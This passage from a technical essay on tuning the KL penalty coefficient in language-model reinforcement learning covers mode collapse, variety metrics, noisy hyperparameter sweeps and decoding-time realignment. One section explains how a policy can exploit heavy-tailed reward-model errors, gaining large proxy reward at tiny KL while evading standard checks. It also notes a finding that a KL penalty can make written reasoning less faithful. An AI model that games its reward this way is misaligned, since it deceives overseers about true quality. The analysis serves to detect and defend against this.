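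In one of their examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1. The reference gives the common answer about 6.7 times as often. The formula gives these odds for the best policy:

| β | Common answer : rare answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 : 1 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 : 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 : 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 : 11 billion |
| 0.001 | 1 : 10¹⁰⁸ |

The two answers are equally likely at β = 0.132. At the common value of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³. A real run may stop long before it reaches such a policy, but training pushes toward it. An entropy bonus has the same weakness.

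When all correct answers earn the same reward, the best policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions at any positive KL coefficient β, so lowering β does not increase a rarer solution's share of the correct answers. Adding a separate entropy bonus, with coefficient α, does increase that share because it flattens the reference distribution. With α = β, odds of 15 to 1 between two correct answers become 3.9 to 1. The bonus also makes incoherent text more likely, which limits how large α can be.

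GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They used several seeds and KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03. Most runs reached a reward close to 1, but all except one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. This loss of variety does not show in the reward curve, because a model that always answers 1 earns as much as one that uses both numbers.

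This collapse goes further than the formula predicts, since the best policy would keep the starting model's odds. It also departs from an idealized theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which policy-gradient training converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the start. A simplified policy shows how ordinary training can overshoot. Give each answer its own adjustable score, and let its probability be proportional to the exponential of that score. A gradient step on the expected reward changes the score of answer i in proportion to

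$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.01, and everything else is wrong. The average reward is 0.16, so their scores rise by 0.126 and 0.0084 per unit of step size. The common answer gains 15 times as much, and the gap widens until nearly all answers are correct. The KL penalty pulls the odds back, but the strength of its pull is proportional to β. Random differences between batches can widen the gap too, and may explain why not every run settled on the starting model's favorite.

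This arithmetic fits *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and treats the KL penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the order of the two models in the KL divergence, because the usual order is said to favor a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this holds for policies too simple to represent several peaks, but need not hold for a flexible language model. Their ordinary runs lost variety with the penalty in either order.

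The paper's remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of rare good answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely under the best policy. For two correct answers with reference odds of 15 to 1, the rarer one receives an extra reward of β log 15, or 0.0027 at β = 0.001. With this change, many runs learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often. An adjustment too small to notice on a reward curve can therefore determine whether the best policy uses one answer or both.

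### Measuring variety

For tasks with a checker, researchers often measure variety by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 30% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@64 is nearly 100%. If training makes it solve six of the problems every time and the other four never, both figures become 60%. The average reward has doubled, but someone who can check many attempts now gets solutions to fewer problems.

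Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that RLVR frequently lowers pass@k while raising pass@1, often along with forgetting. Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off with GRPO on MATH. In tests on mathematics and database queries, Li and colleagues improved both pass@1 and pass@k and prevented forgetting outside the training domain by using a different divergence in the penalty. This doesn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, because the formula describes the end point of training and a penalty can also change the path.

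Open-ended tasks have no single agreed measure. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward and scored the results for variety in wording and meaning. They also used a second reward model that was not used in training. RLOO is an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

| Model | Training reward | Second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
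|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 |
| MARA, opposite-order penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 |

Both ordinary methods made the wording more varied but the meaning less so, and a team that counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that variety had improved. RLOO had the highest training reward, but the second reward model scored MARA's answers higher.

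A simpler check is to ask the model for random choices. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models collapse to one answer on such requests, and that the problem gets worse at every stage of post-training. The same models can describe the requested distribution correctly. This evidence covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of β.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

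A KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from errors in a reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential $e^{-ax}$ with a > 0.

The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. Suppose the reward depends only on the finished text, U has a finite average and a heavy tail under the reference model, and V has a light tail. Then for any reward level M and any KL limit ε, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL below ε. As the KL of such policies approaches zero, their average true value approaches a level no higher than the reference model's.

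The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t, raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and scale down the rest. Those responses are each worth more than t, so they contribute more than (c/t) × t = c to the average reward. The KL is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)},$$

where P(U > t) is the probability under the reference. With a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises. The gain in reward stays at c or more.

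The table shows this for c = 10 with a heavy tail, P(U > t) = 1/t², and a light tail, P(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Heavy tail: reward gain | Heavy tail: KL (nats) | Light tail: reward gain | Light tail: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.082 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.011 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 | 10 | 10.0 |

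With the light tail, each point of reward gained adds about one nat of KL. With the heavy tail, a gain of 20 points adds almost none, so no ordinary β would prevent it. The usual checks would miss the problem, because the reward curve would show a large improvement and the KL would look safe. In the middle row, someone who read 20 random samples would have a 98% chance of seeing only normal responses.

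The theorem proves that these policies exist, but it does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, in which case the true value might still improve. They are more concerned about training that caps the KL or steers it to a target. Once the proxy reward is very large, a policy with a fixed KL limit gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

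They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one would be a very poor exploit, because using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

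This is reassuring about those two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. Light tails alone don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value can grow without limit as β falls when V and X both have light tails, but the proof also assumes that V and X are independent and that V has no upper bound. Independence is doubtful in practice, and they suggest that dependence between error and quality explains the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed.

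A bounded reward, such as 0 or 1 from a checker, rules out the heavy-tailed failure, though a policy can still exploit a faulty checker. Clipping a learned reward also rules out that failure, but it can introduce a new error if extreme values matter, as with profits in stock trading.

Another approach is to correct the reward instead of raising β. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) adds a bonus designed to hedge against errors in the learned reward and uses no explicit KL penalty. Its best version reached a peak gold reward of 1.43 on held-out prompts, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

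### Measurements for judging a coefficient

A stronger penalty can also do harm that the reward does not show. In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reported a preliminary finding that a KL penalty can make a model's written reasoning a less faithful account of its behavior.

When several coefficients give similar rewards, the measurements below are a better basis for choosing between them than small differences in the reward curve.

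| Possible harm | What to measure | Basis of the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | scores on earlier skills; KL from the original checkpoint | 3-billion-parameter language models and a small image classifier, with no KL penalty |
| Loss of variety | pass@k; number of distinct good answers | exact formula for the best policy; a task with two correct answers |
| Exploited reward errors | ratings from people or a separate judge; the highest-scoring responses | proof that harmful policies exist; tests of two reward models |

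KL is easy to record, but it can't replace direct tests of earlier skills, because in the language models it left 29% of the variation in forgetting unexplained. The k in pass@k should match the number of attempts users will make. A model that gives each user one answer to a mathematics problem may lose little from reduced variety, but a model that proposes candidate drugs for laboratory tests could lose most of its value. To find exploited errors, a team should sort a large sample of outputs by reward and read the highest-scoring ones, since a small random sample will usually miss them.

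The formulas for the best policy and the theorem about heavy tails hold for models of any size if their assumptions are met, but the experiments are much narrower. The forgetting study never varied β, and the two-answer task varied it only in a setting where nearly every ordinary run collapsed. A team therefore cannot use either one to predict how many more earlier skills or distinct answers its own model would keep if it raised β from 0.001 to 0.01.

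## What a few informal runs can and cannot establish

Many teams choose a coefficient by trying a few values once each and keeping the one that looks best. These runs can show that a value works and rule out very bad ones, but they can't rank values that perform about equally well. The best run's score also usually overstates how well its value performs.

### The case for informal tuning

Thorough sweeps are practical mainly for small models. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) reports more than 4.3 million PPO runs, which took about 4.5 GPU-years in total. Each run averaged only about 33 seconds of GPU time because it trained a small network to control a simulated robot. A single run with a large language model can occupy many GPUs for days, and every extra run in a sweep uses compute that could have gone to longer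 training.

Bad settings also tend to be easy to spot early. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied the settings of PPO and two other algorithms in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, using simple control problems, grid worlds and simulated robots, with five seeds per setting. Good settings usually led to fast learning, while performance with bad ones deteriorated soon after training began. Scores mostly changed gradually as the values changed, so someone who stops bad runs early and moves towards better values should reach reasonable settings.

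A small tuning budget can match a large one. In experiments by Eimer and colleagues on three video games, an automated search with 16 runs found settings that ranked slightly ahead of a published method's own, which its developers had tuned with 810 runs. But the search was systematic, and the researchers checked its choices on new seeds, a step that informal tuning usually omits.

If results barely change across a range of coefficients, any value in that range will do. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports models trained with GRPO on MATH at KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.05. They solved 73.68% and 73.65% of the test problems, respectively, so choosing between the two values more carefully would have made almost no difference on this test.

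Flat results can also come from an insensitive test. In the same project, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.04% when trained on the MATH training set, 73.64% when trained on a tenth of that set, and 74.00% when trained on the test questions. If even training on the test questions barely changes a benchmark score, a flat score on that benchmark can't show that a coefficient is harmless. Flat results were rare in the experiments by Eimer and colleagues, where the worst value tested came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases.

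### Picking the best of several noisy runs

Suppose a team tries five coefficients that are in fact equally good, with one run each, and chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution is on average

$$5\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^4\,dz \approx 1.163,$$

where φ is the normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a draw below z. The integral multiplies each value z by the probability density of one draw landing there while the other four fall below it, and the 5 counts the draws that could be the highest. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives 1.163 × 2 ≈ 2.3 points. The best coefficient looks about 2.3 points better than it is, and a second run with it would on average lose the whole advantage.

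| Coefficients tried, one run each | Average overstatement of the winner (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |

On average, the lowest of the five scores is 2.3 points too low, so the best and worst coefficients appear to differ by 4.7 points. A chart of these runs would seem to show that the coefficient matters.

Choosing the winning value does no harm here, because all five values are equally good, but the team misleads readers if it publishes the winning score as the method's performance or describes the winning value as the optimum. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies the main difficulty in tuning for the best possible result as estimating the maximum of a noisy function.

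In *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, Yu and Yu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to tell real faces from photographs, screens and masks, and tested it on two collections of images unlike its training data. They ran β = 0.04, 0.1 and 0.2 once each, then repeated 0.1, which did best, with two more seeds. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

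| Run | LCC-FASD images | MSU-MFSD images |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.04 | 0.280 | 0.432 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.285 | 0.428 |
| β = 0.1, original seed | 0.273 | 0.409 |
| β = 0.1, second seed | 0.277 | 0.404 |
| β = 0.1, third seed | 0.282 | 0.427 |

Yu and Yu conclude from the single runs that the useful range of β is "narrow and bracketed on both sides". But on MSU-MFSD, the third seed at β = 0.1 differed from the run at 0.2 by only 0.001. On LCC-FASD, the two new seeds averaged 0.2795, practically the same as the single run at 0.04. β = 0.1 may still be the best of the three values, especially on MSU-MFSD, but these runs don't show that the range is narrow, and readers could not have seen this without the extra seeds.

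Eimer and colleagues measured how much a setting's score can depend on the seed used to choose it. They tuned PPO with two search methods on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that must swing upright, and then tested the chosen settings on new seeds.

| Search method | Seeds used for tuning | Score on tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| Evolutionary search | 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 |
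| Random search | 1 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| Random search | 3 | 88.2 | 98.8 |

The evolutionary search looked better on the tuning seeds but did far worse on the new ones. It screens many settings in short runs and continues only the best, so it may have had more chances to find one that suited a particular seed. That would match the calculation above, in which trying more values increases the overstatement. On this task, tuning on three seeds helped random search but not the evolutionary search, so adding a few tuning seeds does not guarantee that the chosen settings will work on new seeds.

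### How many runs a small difference takes

To compare two coefficients fairly, a team can train each of them n times and compare the averages. If single runs have standard deviation σ, the difference between the averages has standard deviation σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires the observed difference to exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, so

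$$\delta = (1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With σ = 2 and δ = 1, this is 2 × 7.85 × 4 ≈ 62.8, or 63 runs per coefficient.

| True difference (points) | Runs per coefficient, σ = 2 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 252 |

The formula assumes the team already knows σ. A team that has to estimate σ from the same runs needs slightly more runs, and with one run per coefficient it can't estimate σ at all. Single runs are still good at finding gross failures, because these often lower scores by far more than the 8 points in the first row.

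If one coefficient is truly 1 point better than another, it scores higher in a single-run comparison only 64% of the time. If it is 1 point better than four others, it scores highest about one time in three, so a team that picks from single runs loses two-thirds of a point on average. Running each of the five values 63 times would take 315 runs, which most developers would reasonably skip for a gain of two-thirds of a point. A researcher who claims that 0.02 beats 0.05 by a point still needs the repeated runs, because the claim is about the difference itself.

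The number of runs needed depends on the noise level. Across the four iGRPO runs described earlier, the average score over six benchmarks varied by only 0.38 points. If that is the true noise, 3 runs per coefficient would detect a 1-point difference, but detecting the best coefficient's 0.36-point lead over no penalty would take 18. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Jordan and colleagues (2024) suggesting that reliable benchmarking of reinforcement learning methods is computationally infeasible.

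The calculation also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but Adkins and colleagues note that reinforcement learning results are often skewed or fall into separate clusters. With a given coefficient, training might go well in 80% of runs and collapse in the other 20%. One run would then have an 80% chance of showing no collapse, and three runs would have a 51% chance. It would take 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. A few successful runs show that a setting can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it fails.

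### Noise from the test

Evaluation also adds chance differences to those from training, because a language model samples its answers and the same trained model scores differently each time it is tested. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this by testing nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each, without retraining them. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. In their later, standardized tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between tests.

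Testing noise and a training noise of 2 points give a combined standard deviation of 5.2 points, so detecting a 1-point difference takes 425 training runs per coefficient. Averaging ten tests of each trained model reduces this to 99 runs. More testing can't reduce it below 63, because the training noise alone requires that many.

Scores also depend on hardware and evaluation software. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8% for one model and 6% for another. When they compared two evaluation programs, one model scored 26.6% on both, while another scored 22.2% on one and 17.7% on the other. These scores are averages over only three seeds, so part of that gap may be chance. A team that compares its own β = 0.01 with a published result for β = 0.001 could easily be measuring differences in hardware or software.

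The team then re-tested published models under one standard procedure, with ten seeds on the smallest benchmarks. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks for three models trained with reinforcement learning from the model that scored 28.7%. In the re-test, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, and none showed a statistically significant improvement on any benchmark. The re-test did confirm larger gains. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, reached 37.0%, and another recipe raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH problems.

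These experiments show that noise from testing can be larger than the effects most β sweeps report. Because they used published checkpoints, they don't measure how much a new training run with the same settings would differ.

### More tuning for the new method than for the baseline

Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good, and a team tries five coefficients for the new method but runs the baseline once. If the coefficient has no effect, all six runs are equally likely to score highest, so the new method has a 5 in 6 chance of winning. With a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, its best run leads the baseline by an average of 2.3 points, as before. If the coefficient does matter, the baseline is at a further disadvantage because the team hasn't tuned its coefficient.

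The face experiments have this imbalance. Yu and Yu wanted to show that a reward from a judge model, which checks the policy's reasoning against the image, improves results. They tested seven configurations with the judge, varying its weight, the learning rate and β, but only one without it. The best configuration had an error rate of 0.409 on the MSU-MFSD images, against 0.429 without the judge. The standard deviation across their three seeds was 0.012. If all seven configurations were equally good, chance alone would make the best look about 0.016 better than it is, which is most of the 0.020 gap. The two later seeds, which played no part in the selection, averaged 0.4155. The judge may help, but the comparison is biased in its favor.

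Running the baseline with its published settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because those settings came from another codebase or task. Eimer and colleagues describe a subtler bias, in which a team reports its own method on the seeds it used for tuning and the baseline on new ones. The Acrobot results suggest that this alone could determine which method looks better. Eimer and colleagues add that readers can almost never detect this, because papers rarely say which seeds were used for tuning and which for testing.

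### Choosing on the test set

Developers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for measuring the final result. If they choose β by its score on the test set, the reported score includes the overstatement calculated above.

Adnan, Srun and Kuhn (2026), in *From Evaluation to Optimisation*, are unusually open about having done this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to identify security weaknesses in Python code, using the categories of the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue. The score is a total penalty for wrong categories, so lower is better. They compared group sizes of 8 and 16, β values of 0.02 and 0.04, several training datasets and different lengths of training. They had no validation set for these runs, so they chose the best run by its score on the test benchmark.

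The winner reduced the penalty by 27.9%, from 753.2 to 543.1. Adnan and colleagues call this an optimistic estimate and also report an 8.3% reduction for their default settings, which didn't depend on the test data. But the default run used less training data, so the gap between the two figures is not all due to selection.

By a rough calculation, selecting the best of 17 results probably inflated the reported 210-point improvement without accounting for all of it. The winning model's penalty had a standard deviation of 26.1 across six tests with sampled answers. If training noise were about the same size, the best of 17 equally good configurations would look 47 points better than it was. The size of the training noise is a guess, because each configuration was trained only once.

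Their statistical tests don't remove the problem. One gives p = 0.005 for the difference between the winner and the untrained model, but it compares repeated answers from a single trained model that the team had already selected on the same benchmark. It therefore provides little evidence that the recipe would work again. The team also argues that six separate configurations all beat the untrained model, which would happen by chance 1 time in 64. That count leaves out a seventh configuration with the same starting model, which did much worse after training on data from other kinds of weakness. The team had a reason to exclude it, but if it is included, the chance of at least six successes in seven is 1 in 16.

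Chen and colleagues made a similar choice in one experiment in their paper on flawed evaluation. They trained models on problems of different difficulty, chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on a balanced test set, and then compared the models on that same set.

When many teams tune against one public benchmark, the field as a whole can select on the test set even if no single paper tries many values. Hochlehnert and colleagues found signs of this with LIMR, a method that raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, while the score on the 2025 edition fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Developers may have kept the settings that did well on the 2024 questions, although training data that resembled those questions would produce the same pattern.

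### Settings that interact

Informal tuning usually changes one setting at a time. This works when each setting's best value doesn't depend on the others, but the best values of β and the learning rate can depend strongly on each other. In the simplified model from the section on training setups, suppose the best policy is at distance 10 from the reference. A team starts with β = 0.01 and a low learning rate, which takes the policy to 4.9. Raising only β, to 0.1, takes it to 3.9, and raising only the learning rate, by a factor of twenty, takes it to 63. Both results are further from 10, so the team concludes that its original settings are best, although making both changes together would have put the policy at 10.

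The runs by Adnan and colleagues may show a real interaction. The table gives the penalty after two and four passes through the same training data.

| Group size and β | 2 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 8, β = 0.04 | 614.1 | 609.7 |
| 8, β = 0.02 | 584.3 | 571.4 |
| 16, β = 0.04 | 570.1 | 708.2 |
| 16, β = 0.02 | 546.2 | 642.1 |

Groups of 16 did better than groups of 8 by about 40 points after two passes, but worse by 71 and 99 points after four. A team that settled the group size in short runs and then trained for longer would have chosen the wrong size. The lower β did better in all four comparisons, which is mild evidence in its favor. But the four-pass results continue the two-pass runs, so there are only two independent comparisons.

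The team concludes from the two-pass results that the effects of group size and β are roughly additive. Lowering β reduced the penalty by 29.8 with groups of 8 and by 23.9 with groups of 16. But if each result had a standard deviation of 26, the difference between those two reductions would have a standard deviation of 52, so four runs could not reveal even a strong interaction.

Evidence from smaller problems is more reassuring. Eimer and colleagues looked for interactions between settings on two simple control tasks and found almost no complicated ones. One or two settings accounted for most of the variation on each task, but they weren't the same settings on both, so a team can't know in advance that β is safe to ignore.

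### What a fixed setting loses on other tasks

Most studies ask how well an algorithm performs after tuning. Adkins and colleagues instead measured how much of that performance depends on tuning for each task. They first rescale the scores on each task so that 0 is the 5th percentile of all results and 1 is the 95th. Writing Γ(e, h) for the rescaled score of setting h on task e, and averaging over tasks, they define sensitivity as

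$$\underset{e}{\mathrm{average}}\;\max_h\,\Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h\;\underset{e}{\mathrm{average}}\;\Gamma(e,h).$$

Suppose setting A scores 0.9 on one task and 0.3 on another, while setting B scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.85. The best single setting is B, which averages 0.65. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.20, which is the average score lost by using even the best single setting for both tasks. Tuning on the first task alone would select A, which averages only 0.60.

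The team applied the measure to PPO and six variants on five simulated robots. They tried every combination of five entropy coefficients from 0.001 to 10, five learning rates for each of PPO's two networks, and five values of another setting, with 200 runs per combination. Although the tasks were fairly similar, no single combination did as well across the robots as settings tuned for each one.

Three of the variants rescale the advantages, which developers had expected to make an entropy coefficient easier to choose across tasks. All three improved the tuned scores but also increased sensitivity, and in two of them sensitivity rose by more than the score did. A paper that reported only tuned results would have presented these variants as plain improvements. GRPO also rescales advantages, but within each group of responses, and results from robots don't show whether this increases sensitivity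 too.

Adkins and colleagues also counted how many of the four settings they had to tune for each task to reach 95% of the best score. Scores leveled off after three settings for some variants but kept rising almost steadily for others. For the latter, tuning only the entropy coefficient would have missed much of the gain.

Researchers raised these concerns well before reinforcement learning was commonly applied to language models. Eimer and colleagues cite Henderson et al. (2018), Engstrom et al. (2020) and Andrychowicz et al. (2021) as showing that small changes to an algorithm or its code can greatly affect its results.

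### What an unsupported constant leaves unknown

When a paper reports β = 0.02 and a final score but not how the team chose β, its readers face three separate problems.

Other teams may be unable to reproduce a result from a few informal runs. One cause is missing information about the setup, which published code can supply. But even with identical code, a team that trains with a new seed and gets a lower score needs to know how much runs normally vary. If someone repeated the best run of Adnan and colleagues and got a penalty of 600 instead of 543, they couldn't tell from the published results whether the replication had failed, because the original figure comes from one training run.

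Readers also can't tell whether the value was critical. Perhaps 0.01 and 0.04 would have worked equally well, or perhaps the method works only at 0.02. A few extra runs can sometimes settle this. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their main experiments, then repeated the comparison between training on the training set and training on the test set at 0.001 and 0.05. On two benchmarks, the relative gap stayed between 0.25% and 1.58%, so their claim that the gap is small holds across a fiftyfold range of β. Four pairs of runs were enough because the claim didn't depend on which coefficient was best.

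Finally, readers don't know where the value stops working. He et al. improved their results by raising PPO's upper clipping limit to 0.265, but 0.28 made entropy rise sharply. If they had reported only 0.265, readers would not have known about the problem at 0.28. Naming the other values isn't enough without their results. Wu et al. tried 0.03 but gave no results for it, so readers can't tell whether it failed or worked just as well. Repeating the original run with more seeds would make its score more reliable but wouldn't show how other values perform, because every repeat would use the same coefficient.

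## Cheaper sweeps and what to report

A sweep usually gives one score per coefficient, measured at the end of training. Developers can learn more from the same computing budget with three shortcuts, though each relies on an assumption that can fail. They can test earlier checkpoints as well, mix two existing models to imitate one trained with a different coefficient, or tune on smaller models and shorter runs.

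### Comparing runs at equal divergence

Suppose a run with β = 0.05 ends 5 nats from the reference and scores 54%, while a run with β = 0.01 ends at 20 nats and scores 59%. These scores don't show that the lower coefficient is better, because they were measured at different distances. The second run was also 5 nats from the reference earlier in training, and if its checkpoint there scored 54%, the two policies were equally good at the same distance. In that case, the coefficient affected only how far each policy had moved by the end.

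A team can test several checkpoints from each run on held-out prompts and plot quality against KL from the starting model. It has to measure KL the same way every time, on fresh responses at one sampling temperature. Ten checkpoints from a run give ten points on a curve, but they all share one seed, so a lucky run can raise the whole curve. The team still needs repeated runs.

If different coefficients produce the same curve, as Gao and colleagues found, β acts like early stopping. One long run with a weak penalty then traces the whole curve, and the team can use it to choose a β or a stopping point that leaves the policy near the peak.

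Sometimes β changes the curve itself. A weak penalty may let entropy collapse, so the policy moves the same distance but ends with fewer distinct answers. Using the k3 estimate in the loss can also change the curve, because that loss has a different best policy. In these cases the team has to compare whole curves, including measures of variety, and can't infer one coefficient's results from another's.

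Comparing runs at equal KL is fairer for different coefficients on one model than for different models. Gao and colleagues found that the best KL was nearly the same for policies of two sizes. However, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports that training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty stayed stable while using only a small amount of KL, and concludes that suitable KL budgets vary with model size.

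The creative-writing sweep by Raychev and colleagues shows why teams should save raw KL measurements. Among checkpoints with a saved KL value, the highest rating at β = 0.1 came at a KL of 0.061, and the highest at β = 0.002 came at 0.887, about 15 times as large. To separate the effect of β from the effect of distance, we would need the β = 0.002 policy's rating when its KL passed 0.061. But the team saved only smoothed KL values, some of them negative, so we can't use the plot to tell the two effects apart.

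### Imitating another coefficient without retraining

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to approximate a policy trained at one coefficient by using a policy trained at another. Their method starts from the formula for the best policy, rearranged as

$$e^{r(y)/\beta} = Z\,\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The best policy for the coefficient β/λ multiplies the reference by $e^{\lambda r(y)/\beta}$, which is the left side of this equation raised to the power λ. Substituting the right side removes the reward:

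$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi^*_\beta(y)^{\lambda}.$$

In logarithms, this is a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities, with weight λ on the trained model and 1 − λ on the reference. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference, λ = 1 gives the trained model, and λ above 1 imitates a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

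In the earlier example with three responses, λ = 0.2 turns the policy for β = 0.2 into the policy for β = 1.

| Response | Reference | Policy at β = 0.2 | (Policy ÷ reference)^0.2 | Reference × previous column | Rescaled to sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0038 | 0.336 | 0.302 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.057 | 0.913 | 0.082 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.939 | 2.48 | 0.025 | 0.06 |

The last column matches the probabilities calculated directly from the rewards in the first section. In the other direction, λ = 5 turns the β = 1 policy into the β = 0.2 policy, but it also magnifies errors. If imperfect training leaves the log-odds between two responses off by 0.2, λ = 5 raises the error to 1, which distorts the odds by a factor of 2.7. With λ = 0.2, the error shrinks to 0.04. Training with a weak penalty and imitating stronger ones is therefore safer than the reverse, provided the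 weakly penalized run does not degrade.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The formula is exact for whole responses, but computing it would require summing over every possible response, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. At each position, they run both models on the text so far, average the models' raw token scores with weights λ and 1 − λ, and sample the next token from the result. This rescales the probabilities at every token, whereas the exact formula rescales them once for the whole response.

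A two-token example shows the difference. Suppose the reference policy generates "Xa" with probability 0.50, "Yb" with probability 0.05 and "Yc" with probability 0.45. "Yb" earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The best policy for β = 0.2 starts with Y 94% of the time, and after Y it nearly always continues with b. The table compares two ways to approximate the β = 1 policy using this one.

| Response | Exact policy at β = 1 | Token-by-token mixing |
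|---|---|---|
| Xa | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Yb | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Yc | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Token-by-token mixing gives Y too much probability. At β = 0.2, starting with Y is worthwhile because b almost always follows. At β = 1, starting with Y is worth less because c usually follows and earns no reward, but the mixing rule for the first token doesn't account for what comes next.

### How well the imitation worked

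Liu and colleagues compared the method with models they trained separately at each coefficient. In a simple task that rewarded summaries of a certain length, the mixed and separately trained models earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths.

They then trained a T5-Large model to summarize Reddit posts at β = 0.1 and used it to imitate models trained with coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger language model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. Mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and both sets of win rates indicated that 0.1 was too strong a penalty. A second test measured how often a model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. On this test, the gap between mixed and retrained models grew with λ. The method was therefore good enough to find a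 better coefficient for this task, but win rates alone did not show all of the error at large λ.

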